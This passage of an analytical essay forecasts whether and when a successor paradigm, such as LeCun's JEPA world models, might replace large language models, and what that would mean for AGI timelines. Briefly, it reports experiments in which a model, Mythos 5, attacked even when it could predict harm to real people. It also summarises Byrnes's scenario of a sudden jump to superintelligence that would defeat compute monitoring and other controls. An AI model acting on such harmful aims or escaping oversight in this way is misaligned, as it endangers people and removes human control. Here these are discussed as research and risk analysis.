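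That could easily be too high, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Alexander thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out, so that advances come at roughly constant intervals. In that case, calendar time is the right measure. Many of the new researchers are also improving LLMs instead of looking for a replacement.

Inventing a successor is different from bringing it into wide use, which took five years for the transformer. Counting from one invention to the next gives a median date of 2035 for a new paradigm. If that paradigm also needed five years to become dominant, it would take over in 2040. Counting instead from the breakthrough of LLMs in 2022 to the breakthrough of their successor gives 2030. Alexander expects the delay between invention and wide use to be shorter next time.

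The delay also means that the years since 2017 may not all count as failures in Laplace's sense. In 2017 few people could have known that the transformer would become the basis of nearly all leading AI. If it takes five years to recognise such an invention, only the first four years after the transformer can be counted as failures. Applying Gott's formula to those four years gives a 56% chance that somebody has invented the successor in the five years since. The five-year assumption comes from a single case, but the possibility that a successor has already been invented is a reason to look at existing rival designs instead of waiting for an announcement.

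### Adoption curves

Once a challenger has some users, a forecaster can extrapolate its share of the market. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a method that fitted a wide range of past replacements remarkably well. Let *f* be the new technology's share, so that the old one has 1 − *f*. In the form given by Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, the ratio of new to old grows exponentially:

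*f*/(1 − *f*) = e^(*c* × (*t* − *h*)),

where *h* is the date at which the new technology reaches half the market and *c* sets the speed. The share itself follows an S-curve. On a logarithmic scale the ratio makes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Fisher and Pry defined the takeover time as the time a new technology needs to go from 10% of the market to 90%. Over that period, the ratio of its market share to the old technology's rises from 1/9 to 9. If the ratio grows exponentially at rate *c*, this takes ln(81)/*c*, or about 4.4/*c*. Among the 17 replacements they studied, the takeover time ranged from under nine years for detergents replacing soap to 58 years for synthetic rubber. A new type of steel furnace took 10.5 years. Synthetic rubber deviated most from the curve because governments pushed its production hard during the Second World War.

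Suppose a successor to large language models has 1% of some market in 2028 and 3% in 2029. The ratio of its share to the rest of the market roughly triples, from 0.0101 to 0.0309. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate, the successor reaches half the market in early 2032 and 90% around the start of 2034. But if its true share in 2028 was 1.5%, an error of only half a percentage point, the ratio only doubled, and the successor would reach half the market in late 2033, almost two years later.

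A forecaster would also have to decide what to count.

| Successor's share of | What a rise would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Interest among researchers | Many designs attract papers but never leave the laboratory |
| Computing power used for training | Where companies are placing their bets | Companies publish little about it |
| The 20 best models on a broad index | Ability to compete at the frontier | One new model changes the share by five percentage points |
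| Work done for customers | Actual use | A better system may lead on capability long before most customers switch |

Hybrid models make all these counts disputable. Market share can also mislead people who care about total use. If the market grows fourfold while LLMs' share falls from 100% to 50%, LLM use still doubles.

Even a well-chosen share gives little early warning because, as Peterka acknowledges, the model "cannot forecast the birth of a new technology". The forecaster has to add each newcomer by hand, which Peterka does by estimating its costs. In his version, the speed of replacement depends on how technologies differ in production cost and in the investment they need. He assumes that an established technology has to pay for its own growth. Investors have put large sums into AI companies without waiting for profits, so a challenger with rich backers could grow much faster than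 the model would predict from its costs, or an unprofitable incumbent could hold on for longer.

Businesses may replace software faster than steel companies replace furnaces. A steel company that adopts a new furnace has to build it, while a business that buys AI over the internet can sometimes switch models by changing a line of code. Takeover times for older technologies are therefore a poor guide to how long replacing LLMs would take, though the adoption curve might still have the same shape.

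The method's best-known failure was in energy forecasting. In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti extended Fisher and Pry's model to several competitors and fitted it to more than a century of data on wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power. The curves fitted so well that he wrote of the system as if it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire et al., 2008) compared his forecast for the end of the 20th century with what happened.

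| Source | Marchetti's forecast share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

Marchetti expected gas to replace oil and coal, but from the mid-1980s the shares of the main fuels barely changed. Nuclear power did not grow as he expected either. Vaclav Smil, an energy researcher, concluded that many forces began to reshape the energy system after 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, and that logistic curves might be unsuitable for long-term energy forecasts.

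Devezas and colleagues think the underlying pattern may have survived. They combine oil and gas into a single source and count improvements in energy efficiency as a competitor. The data then look like a regular series of replacements again. They may have found the real competitors, but they chose the categories after seeing where the old ones failed, and Marchetti could not have known in the 1970s to do the same. AI forecasters today have a similar problem. The real competitor to ever larger LLMs might be smaller LLMs that do the same work more cheaply, which a chart of LLMs against other designs would not show.

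A replacement can also stop partway. A successor might take over robotics and then stall because LLMs remain better at text. The standard curve always ends at 100%, so a forecaster who fits it to the successor's early growth would predict a complete takeover.

### Scaling curves

Researchers can compare two designs before either has customers. They train versions of each with different amounts of computing power and measure the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. For many designs, the loss roughly follows a power law, which appears as a straight line when both loss and computing power are plotted on logarithmic scales. A challenger whose line falls more steeply will eventually overtake the incumbent.

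Suppose that *C* is computing power as a multiple of today's, and that the losses are

incumbent: 10 × *C*^(−0.05)

challenger: 12 × *C*^(−0.06).

These numbers are invented. At today's computing power, where *C* is 1, the challenger's loss is 20% higher than the incumbent's. The two losses are equal when *C*^0.01 = 1.2, so *C* is 1.2^100, or about 80 million. If computing power grows fourfold a year, it reaches that level in about 13 years.

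| Years from now | Incumbent's loss | Challenger's loss | Challenger compared with incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 20% higher |
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 12% higher |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4% higher |
| 15 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3% lower |

A laboratory that looked only at present performance would reject the faster-improving challenger for more than a decade. It would be just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a lower loss as a faster rate of improvement. A design with a 1% lower loss and the same slope would stay exactly 1% ahead as computing power grew. With an exponent of 0.05, it could match the incumbent with about 18% less computing power, which would save a lot of money for a company that spends billions on training.

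The crossing date is very sensitive to the slopes. The lines cross after about 9 years if the challenger's exponent is 0.065 instead of 0.06, and after 26 years if it is 0.055. Researchers usually have to estimate the slopes from small models. In this example, a hundredfold increase in computing power narrows the challenger's disadvantage from 20% to just under 15%, so measurement errors of 1% at each end would be enough to account for much of the difference between those dates.

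The calculation also assumes that computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, which is close to what Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply for better chips and higher spending together. Sustaining that for 13 years would require spending to rise about 150,000-fold, which is impossible. If spending stayed level and only chips improved, at the estimated rate of 1.5-fold a year, the crossing would take 45 years. Unless somebody improved it, a challenger with these curves would probably never replace the incumbent.

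The challenger is quite likely to improve, however, because a new design has received much less attention. Thousands of researchers have spent years tuning transformers, and chip makers have designed hardware for them. In a fair test, researchers would train both designs on the same data and spend the same effort choosing their settings. They would also count the cost of running the finished model, since a state-space model with a slightly higher loss could still be the better choice for very long texts. Without these steps, the comparison may mainly show which design has had more work put into it.

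A loss curve that has been straight so far can also bend. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero, and the curve has to flatten as it approaches the minimum. Both designs have the same minimum when they predict the same text. A forecaster who leaves it out may predict that the two curves will cross when they won't, or miss a crossing that will happen.

A lower pretraining loss doesn't always mean a more capable system, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining curves would have picked GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two. Rival designs may also differ in how much they gain from later training, which pretraining losses don't measure.

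The method works best for rivals that do the same job as an LLM, such as a state-space model trained to predict text. It is much harder to use for a system that learns from video, because errors in predicting the next image and the next word have no common unit. Researchers would have to give both systems the same tasks, such as planning a robot's movements or answering questions about a scene, and plot success against computing power. The results would depend on which tasks they chose.

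## World models and other proposed successors

Yann LeCun expects systems built around a world model to replace LLMs. He left Meta in November 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised a reported $1 billion to build such systems (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Other researchers would keep the LLM and change one part of it, for instance by letting it learn while in use or replacing its transformer.

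### What critics think LLMs lack

At a session in Davos in January 2025, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, LeCun named four abilities he thought LLMs lacked: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. A year later, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), Demis Hassabis gave a similar list: learning from a few examples, continual learning, longer memory, and better reasoning and planning. But Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, while LeCun wanted a completely different approach.

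LeCun's main argument is that the physical world is harder to predict than language. An LLM chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can give each one a probability. There are too many possible images to list this way. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2^100 (about 10^30) forms, and a video frame can take vastly more. In an interview with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that no system can predict every detail of a video, because many of the details are not in the frames it has already seen.

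LeCun also compares the amounts of data that LLMs and children take in. A large LLM trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at about two megabytes a second, the visual cortex has also received about 10^14 bytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

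The comparison is weaker than it looks, because bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a person sees changes little from one moment to the next, whereas people write text to tell each other things. A lot of video is also not enough by itself. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun helped develop, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, yet it is far less capable than a four-year-old. However, its training clips were short and low-resolution, and it could not touch anything.

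LeCun's claims about reasoning and planning are the hardest to defend in late 2026. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises an undated session in which he said that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for every response, however hard the question, and can't think at length. Reasoning models do think at length, by writing many more tokens when a problem is hard. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the July attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of actions toward one goal. This is difficult to explain unless the models have some ability to plan.

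LeCun's argument about predicting consequences is stronger. According to Brown University, he said in April 2026 that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments suggest a slightly different problem. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it could predict that attacking would harm real people, but the prediction did not determine its action. LeCun's design makes prediction a compulsory step in choosing an action, although the designers would still have to make the system count harm against an action.

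The argument from physical skill is the strongest. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports on a talk LeCun gave in Seoul in October. He said that nobody has a robot that can do a job without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. He granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, and said this is because both involve predictable sequences.

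That explanation doesn't fit the results of 2026 very well. Nobody could have predicted the text of a proof that no mathematician had found. LLMs more likely do well at proofs and programs because computers can check them, so reinforcement learning works on them. If so, how well LLMs do a task may depend on how easily a computer can check success, and only partly on whether the task is physical.

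### Predicting representations

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns an observation into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and predicts the next list instead of the next image. Researchers hope the list will keep important, predictable details, such as the path of a rolling ball, and drop unpredictable ones, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree behind it. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature without using the position of each molecule.

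A small example is LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained on recordings of simulated robots and other agents. LeCun is one of the authors. The system has two parts, an encoder and a predictor. If *o*ₜ is the camera image at time *t* and *a*ₜ is the action taken then,

*z*ₜ = encoder(*o*ₜ)

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = predictor(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *z*ₜ is a list of 192 numbers and *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted list for the next moment. The next image then arrives, the encoder turns it into the real *z*ₜ₊₁, and the penalty is the squared distance between the two:

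prediction loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖².

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce this loss. They can easily bring it to zero if the encoder produces the same 192 numbers for every image and the predictor learns to repeat them, but the numbers then carry no information about the images. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM can't reduce its loss this way because its target is the next token in existing text, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

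Maes and colleagues prevent collapse by adding a second penalty. They project the representations of many images onto 1,024 random directions and test whether the values along each direction form a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would give a single spike in every direction and a large penalty. The total loss is

prediction loss + *λ* × bell-curve penalty,

with *λ* normally set to 0.1. Earlier methods needed more delicate balancing. The closest rival that learns directly from images has seven terms in its loss and six settings to tune, while LeWorldModel has one that matters.

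Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used another remedy in *V-JEPA 2*. They hid patches of each video and trained the system to predict the representations of the hidden patches. The targets came from a second copy of the encoder, whose parameters were a slow-moving average of the first's, and training could not change the targets directly to make them easier to predict. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why.

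A representation can also fail less obviously than by collapsing, by leaving out a detail that matters. When Maes and colleagues converted LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the overall scene was right but the exact angle of the robot's gripper was sometimes lost. They also tested what the model had learned about physics by measuring its prediction error during strange events. The error jumped when an object suddenly moved to a random place. It rose much less when an object changed colour, and that rise was not statistically significant.

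### Planning with a world model

Pretraining on video trains a model to predict what tends to happen, but planning also requires it to predict the effects of its own actions. To build V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), Assran and colleagues therefore froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements.

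To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera image into representations. The planner samples many random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates where each would lead. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted final representation and the goal's, keeps the best few, and samples new sequences similar to them. After several rounds, it chooses a plan. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

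Frequent replanning is necessary because errors accumulate. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a small mistake in the first step distorts all the later ones. If every step had a 95% chance of being close enough, a 10-step plan would have a 60% chance of staying on track and a 50-step plan an 8% chance. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons among their method's main limitations. To address this, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models, in which lower levels predict the next moments in detail and higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. Similarly, a person can plan a trip to Paris without first working out which muscles to move. Researchers have started to build such hierarchies, but they are much less developed than single-level models.

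Planning is also slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to choose each action, while a planner that generates video takes about four minutes. A pick-and-place task in Assran and colleagues' tests allowed 18 steps, so choosing all 18 actions would take nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with the video-generating planner. LeWorldModel, which has only 15 million parameters and does simpler simulated tasks, completes a full plan in under a second.

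### Results on robots

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the place shown in a goal picture and could pick up and place objects, which is impressive for a system with so little robot training. However, the researchers did the higher-level planning for the pick-and-place tests themselves. In addition to the final goal picture, they supplied one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and they fixed how many steps to spend on each stage.

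Results have improved since. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of scoring plans by distance from the goal, because it treats an impossible goal the same as a likely one. Its system, S-JEPA, estimates how likely a robot's action sequence is to reach the goal, in one calculation instead of predicting each step in turn. S-JEPA can also take instructions in words.

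| Test | Distance score, goal picture | S-JEPA, goal picture | S-JEPA, written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm, 100 trials | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Simulated tasks (CALVIN) | 31% | not given | 63% |

The gap between 60 and 85 successes in 100 trials is too large to be mostly luck. The last column shows that a robot can benefit from language even when its model of the world comes from video.

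Developers are also making these models larger. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes versions with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 2.87 million recorded robot movements from 12 kinds of robot. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor had about 300 million parameters and learned from 23,000 recordings. According to *RoboJEPA*, the two are not directly comparable because their training data differ so much. The work is still at an early stage. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited".

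JEPAs could succeed in robotics without replacing LLMs. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system got leading scores for its size on questions about videos. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes projects that add JEPA representations to vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce robot movements. In these systems, the JEPA improves how an existing model represents what it sees. Even if JEPAs did replace LLMs, transformers could still dominate, since both parts of LeWorldModel and of V-JEPA 2 are transformers trained with a different objective.

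### Generated worlds and imagined practice

Other developers use "world model" for systems that do generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, makes a scene from a written description and lets a person move through it, producing 24 frames a second in response to the controls. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, so someone can walk away from a painted wall and find the paint still there when they come back.

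LeCun thinks generating video is the wrong approach for machines that have to act. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". A video generator has to fill in every leaf, so it makes up plausible ones. This hardly matters in a game, but a planner uses computation on details that don't affect the task, and a convincing picture may still show a cup landing in the wrong place. However, people can see a model's mistakes in generated video, which they can't do with 192 numbers.

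Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, first learns a world model from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. An agent then practises inside that model instead of the real game, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to reward. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, though it succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. Collecting diamonds can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. As Maes and colleagues explain, an agent trained this way no longer needs the world model once it starts work, because it has already learned how to act from its simulated experience. It can therefore act quickly, but it needs a reward to train on, while a JEPA planner can be given a new goal picture at any time.

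| System | What it predicts | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM agent | The next token | Writes the action as text, often after written reasoning |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | An abstract representation of the next state | Searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal |
| Genie 3 | The next video frame | Leaves the choice to a person or a separate agent |
| Dreamer 4 | A compressed version of the next frame, and the reward | Follows habits learned by practising inside the model |

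Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and co-founded World Labs, agrees with LeCun that LLMs do not understand physical space. But she argued in a November 2025 essay that a world model should be able to generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, as well as accept many kinds of input and predict the result of an action. World Labs' first product, Marble, makes three-dimensional scenes from text or pictures. A forecast that "world models will replace LLMs" could therefore come true under Li's definition of a world model but not under LeCun's.

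### Whether LLMs already have world models

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the term "world model" is clear enough for the arguments that rely on it. Some researchers say LLMs already contain world models, because predicting text about the world requires one. Mitchell has asked whether LLMs have anything like a compact model that supports explanation and prediction, or just a very large number of rules of thumb.

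In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves changed to suit the altered board. The network therefore seems to have a world model, though later analysis suggested that it worked out the board with many narrow rules, each valid only in certain situations.

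The distinction matters if rules of thumb fail when circumstances change. In another experiment, a transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan gave nearly perfect directions, but its answers implied a street map with roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed a small share of the streets, its directions became much worse, although a driver with an accurate map in mind would have found a way around the closures.

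The best reply from defenders of LLMs is what the models did in 2026, including the proof about fluid flow and the discovery of security flaws in the Linux kernel, which is too complicated for any memorised list of tricks. If LLMs have only a collection of rules of thumb, such a collection can achieve much more than the critics expected. But the results don't settle Mitchell's question, because they come from fields where a model can make many attempts and check them, while a robot can't undo a physical mistake such as dropping a glass.

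### LeCun's forecasts

LeCun has attached dates to his view, which makes it possible to test.

| Made in | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | January 2027 |
| January 2025 | A new paradigm for AI within three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible uses LLMs as the central part of an AI system | January 2030 |
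| April 2026 | Within five years, at best, confidence that researchers are on a good path to human-level AI | April 2031 |

In June 2026 he reportedly said again that LLMs would be largely obsolete within five years, which moves the deadline to the middle of 2031. If a forecast always stays five years away, that is a reason to doubt it, though a single repetition is weak evidence of such a pattern. The April forecast is more cautious than the one in Digital Watch's summary, in which he was optimistic about reaching human-level AI within 5 to 10 years.

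The January 2025 forecasts leave little time for adoption. If the new paradigm appears in early 2028, the start of his window, developers will have two years to stop using LLMs as the core of their systems. The transformer took five years to get from its first paper to ChatGPT, and it didn't have to displace an incumbent backed by hundreds of billions of dollars. Twenty-three months after the forecasts, the leading general systems all still have an LLM at their core. That doesn't refute him, since the window hasn't opened, but a challenger that will replace LLMs by January 2030 should soon start to beat them at something other than controlling robots and understanding video.

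Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, one of LeCun's opponents, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. That forecast comes due in January 2027, as does LeCun's forecast that there would be no human-level AI by then. LeCun's looks much more likely to hold.

LeCun now has a financial interest in LLMs failing, but he made the 2025 forecasts while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. AMI Labs could also do well even if he is wrong. French Tech Journal reports that he wants to sell to industry, for uses such as running power plants and making medicines. The data in those settings come from sensors, and he calls LLMs "completely useless" for such data. A company could dominate that market while everyone else kept using LLMs to write and program.

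### Continual learning

Hassabis complains that models can't learn continuously. A new employee is slow in the first week and much better after six months, but an LLM starts every job with the same parameters.

Developers compensate with long context windows and with files where an agent keeps notes. Someone who reads for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 120,000 words, or 160,000 tokens, so a window of a million tokens holds roughly six days of such reading. Notes last longer, but they help only with what can be put into words, and a skill like playing the violin can't be learned from notes alone.

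A model could keep training on its own experience, but this can damage skills it already had, because the parameters that store a new lesson also store old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new, or by freezing the main network and training a small addition to it. A company would also have to stop a model from learning one customer's secrets and repeating them to another.

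Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that a system trained by imitation can't become a true continual learner. His example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself and adjusting its parameters after each game. Another network, with frozen parameters, could learn to copy the program's moves from records of those games. But to predict how the program will play after a million more games, the network would have to work out everything the program would learn from them. In practice, it would have to run the whole learning process inside itself, which is far more than a network can do while predicting the next move. By the same reasoning, an LLM can copy how an expert writes without acquiring the process that turned a beginner into that expert.

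Some evidence against Byrnes's argument comes from a 2022 experiment in which DeepMind researchers trained a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning programs getting better at simple tasks. With its parameters frozen, the transformer then got better at new tasks by trial and error, using only the history in its context window. A network can therefore learn by imitation how to learn. But the tasks were small, and the history fitted in the window. Byrnes's argument is about learning that goes on so long and changes so much that no window could hold it.

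Supporters of LLMs can also argue that training now involves more than imitation. Reinforcement learning already produces methods that no person demonstrated, and developers can run it after release. A programmer can supply the rule for updating a frozen network, so the network does not have to discover one. If that works, continual learning will become another stage of LLM training, which is how Genewein and colleagues classify it. Byrnes's conclusion would follow only if the available rules added facts and habits but not the kind of understanding a person gains from years in a new field. Then the learning rule would have to change, and the result might not be an LLM.

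### State-space models, hybrids and text diffusion

State-space models attack a more practical problem, the cost of long texts. In the simplest case, the running memory that they use in place of attention is a single number *h*, which changes with each token:

*h*ₜ = *a* × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *x*ₜ,

where *x*ₜ represents the current token, *a* sets how much of the old memory to keep and *b* sets how much of the new token to add. If *a* is 0.9, a token still has 35% of its original weight after 10 steps but only 0.5% after 50. Real models use many thousands of such numbers, which fade at different speeds. In Mamba, a design from 2023, the equivalents of *a* and *b* depend on the token, so the model can hold on to a name and let the filler words go.

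A state-space model's memory has a fixed size, so it can't keep everything. If a contract gives an account number on page 3 and a question about it comes on page 400, a transformer can look back at the number, but a state-space model must have kept it in memory since page 3, before the question appeared. Hybrid models combine the two approaches. If one layer in eight uses attention and the rest use running memories, the stored record of earlier tokens shrinks to about an eighth. For the 70-billion-parameter transformer mentioned earlier, that would cut the memory for a million-token text from 320 gigabytes to about 40, and the model could still look things up. Developers can train all these designs to predict the next token, so they would become part of LLMs, and most users would notice only a lower price.

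Text diffusion changes how a model writes. An ordinary LLM produces one token at a time and doesn't revise earlier ones. To train a common kind of diffusion model, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and have the network predict them. To write something new, the network starts with only blanks, fills in the tokens it rates most probable, and repeats until no blanks are left. Some versions can also revise tokens they have already filled in. A 1,000-token answer takes an ordinary LLM 1,000 steps. A diffusion model might need only 50, although each step covers the whole text and takes more computation.

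The weakness comes from filling several blanks at once. Suppose two blanks should hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model chooses each word independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling in fewer tokens at a time avoids these mistakes but makes generation slower. Diffusion is well suited to editing because the network can use the text on both sides of a gap. Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental diffusion model for text and code in 2025.

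If text diffusion took over, leading AI systems would no longer be based on next-token prediction. But their networks would still learn mainly by predicting missing pieces of human writing, and they would have no more experience of the physical world than today's LLMs. They would pass the test suggested earlier, of whether the main network first learned by predicting text, and LeCun would have the same objections to them.

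## What a change of paradigm would do to pace and risk

Even if LLMs never reach AGI, we can conclude that its dangers are far off, as some people do, only if nothing else is likely to reach it soon either. Even Yann LeCun, who calls LLMs a dead end, has at times been optimistic about human-level AI within 5 to 10 years.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that LLMs are enough for AGI and that, if they are, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If they aren't, somebody has to find a successor, and the chance is 25%. These numbers are invented. The overall chance is

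0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375,

or 37.5%. It falls to 25% if the successor route has no chance of working in time. The table varies both assumptions.

| Chance that LLMs are enough | Total if a successor has a 25% chance | Total if it has a 5% chance | Total if it has no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0% | 25% | 5% | 0% |

Someone certain that LLMs will fail still has to allow a 25% chance of AGI within five years, unless they have a reason to expect a long wait for a successor. By Lindy's rule, the chance of finding a replacement as big as deep learning in that time is about 25%, though developers would then have to turn it into AGI. How long that would take depends on whether progress continues at about the old pace, jumps, or stalls for years.

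### Progress at about the same pace

Scott Alexander expects a new paradigm to take over from LLMs fairly smoothly, with progress resuming at the same rate from the point where they stall. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that earlier paradigms were useful because they let developers keep turning extra computing power into better results after an older method had stopped doing so.

His prediction depends on developers having spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which comes to roughly a thousandfold over five years. A successor could start with that hardware already in place and engineers who know how to run it.

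But developers had to add instruction tuning to LLMs as well as scale them up. A successor may need an equally important addition that nobody can work on until the basic method exists. The successor may also need new data. LLMs could learn from text people had already written, while a system that learns by acting may need experience that nobody has recorded.

Existing data centres would help a successor to LLMs only if it runs well on the same chips. Many world models should, because they are built from transformers. Genewein and colleagues also mention analog computing and artificial neurons that signal in pulses, both of which might require new kinds of hardware. A successor that needed new hardware could take years to catch up with LLMs.

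Genewein and colleagues agree with Alexander about the likely timing, since they expect a paradigm shift mainly in response to LLMs reaching a ceiling. In that case, the public would see progress plateau before a successor appeared. Governments might conclude from this that the danger had passed and relax their rules just as laboratories began to put large amounts of computing power into new methods.

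Progress could also move at a different pace under a new paradigm. The pace roughly doubled around the time developers taught LLMs to reason, and a full change of paradigm might bring larger gains in efficiency. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a method that needed a tenth of the computing power for the same results would deliver a year's growth at once, and one that needed a thousandth would deliver three years' growth.

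### A sudden jump

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts an even larger jump. "Foom" is slang for an AI system's very rapid rise to superintelligence (ability far beyond that of humans in nearly every field). He thinks the jump will come from a system that learns the way the brain does, and he offers the brain as proof that such a method exists. The human brain's design fits in a fairly small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that vast computing power and engineering make up for its absence in LLMs.

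Byrnes guesses that someone could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming chip, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that LLM training took in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. A rule that applied only to training runs above 10^26 operations would have a threshold 5,000 times too high to cover it. Byrnes does not defend this guess in the essay, and it is one of the weakest parts of his case.

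Once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he expects it to need between 0 and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest he expects this stage to last. He doesn't rule out a single training run going from that first step to superintelligence.

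He expects this stage to be short because the system would not learn mainly by imitation. LLMs become useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, so most of the difficult research would come before it could do anything impressive. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and very little more to take far beyond it. Outsiders would have almost no warning, because there would be no trend to extrapolate until the end.

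Byrnes concedes that someone would usually have found such a powerful and lucrative method already, but he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem which was posed in 1859 and still unproven when he wrote. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, so a long record of failure is a poor guide to when a problem will be solved.

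In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter argues that the change would be slower. The main ideas behind LLMs are also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, but developers needed years of research to get this far. The first versions of a new method would probably be inefficient and need a large data centre. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, so that it becomes useful earlier and the transition is more gradual.

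The reply also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from the level of ordinary players to surpassing the best. The reply estimates that, even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If training runs grow fourfold a year, that increase would take about two and a half to four years. A developer who already owned a large data centre would not have to wait that long, so the same data centres that make Alexander's smooth handover plausible could also make a jump faster.

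Much of this disagreement is about whether weak versions of the successor would be useful enough to attract attention. They might be, since researchers already publish steady improvements in world models on simple robot tasks. Byrnes could answer that world models use the wrong method. But he could say the same about any design that improves gradually, so his prediction is hard to test before the jump happens.

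If he is right, most current proposals for controlling AI would fail. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train the system once the method was known, so monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. A single group with a big lead and good secrecy might slow the process, but by months at best. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help the people trying to replace them, who can present their work as safer, although he considers it the most dangerous kind of AI research.

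### Years of delay

Many people who think AI needs a new paradigm expect a long wait, and some of those Sarma and colleagues describe put AGI in the 2050s or later. The history of brain research gives this view some support. Decades of work and billions of dollars have gone into understanding the cortex, but as Byrnes says, the dozens of theories of how it works contradict each other, and none has led to a practical system that can do what the cortex does.

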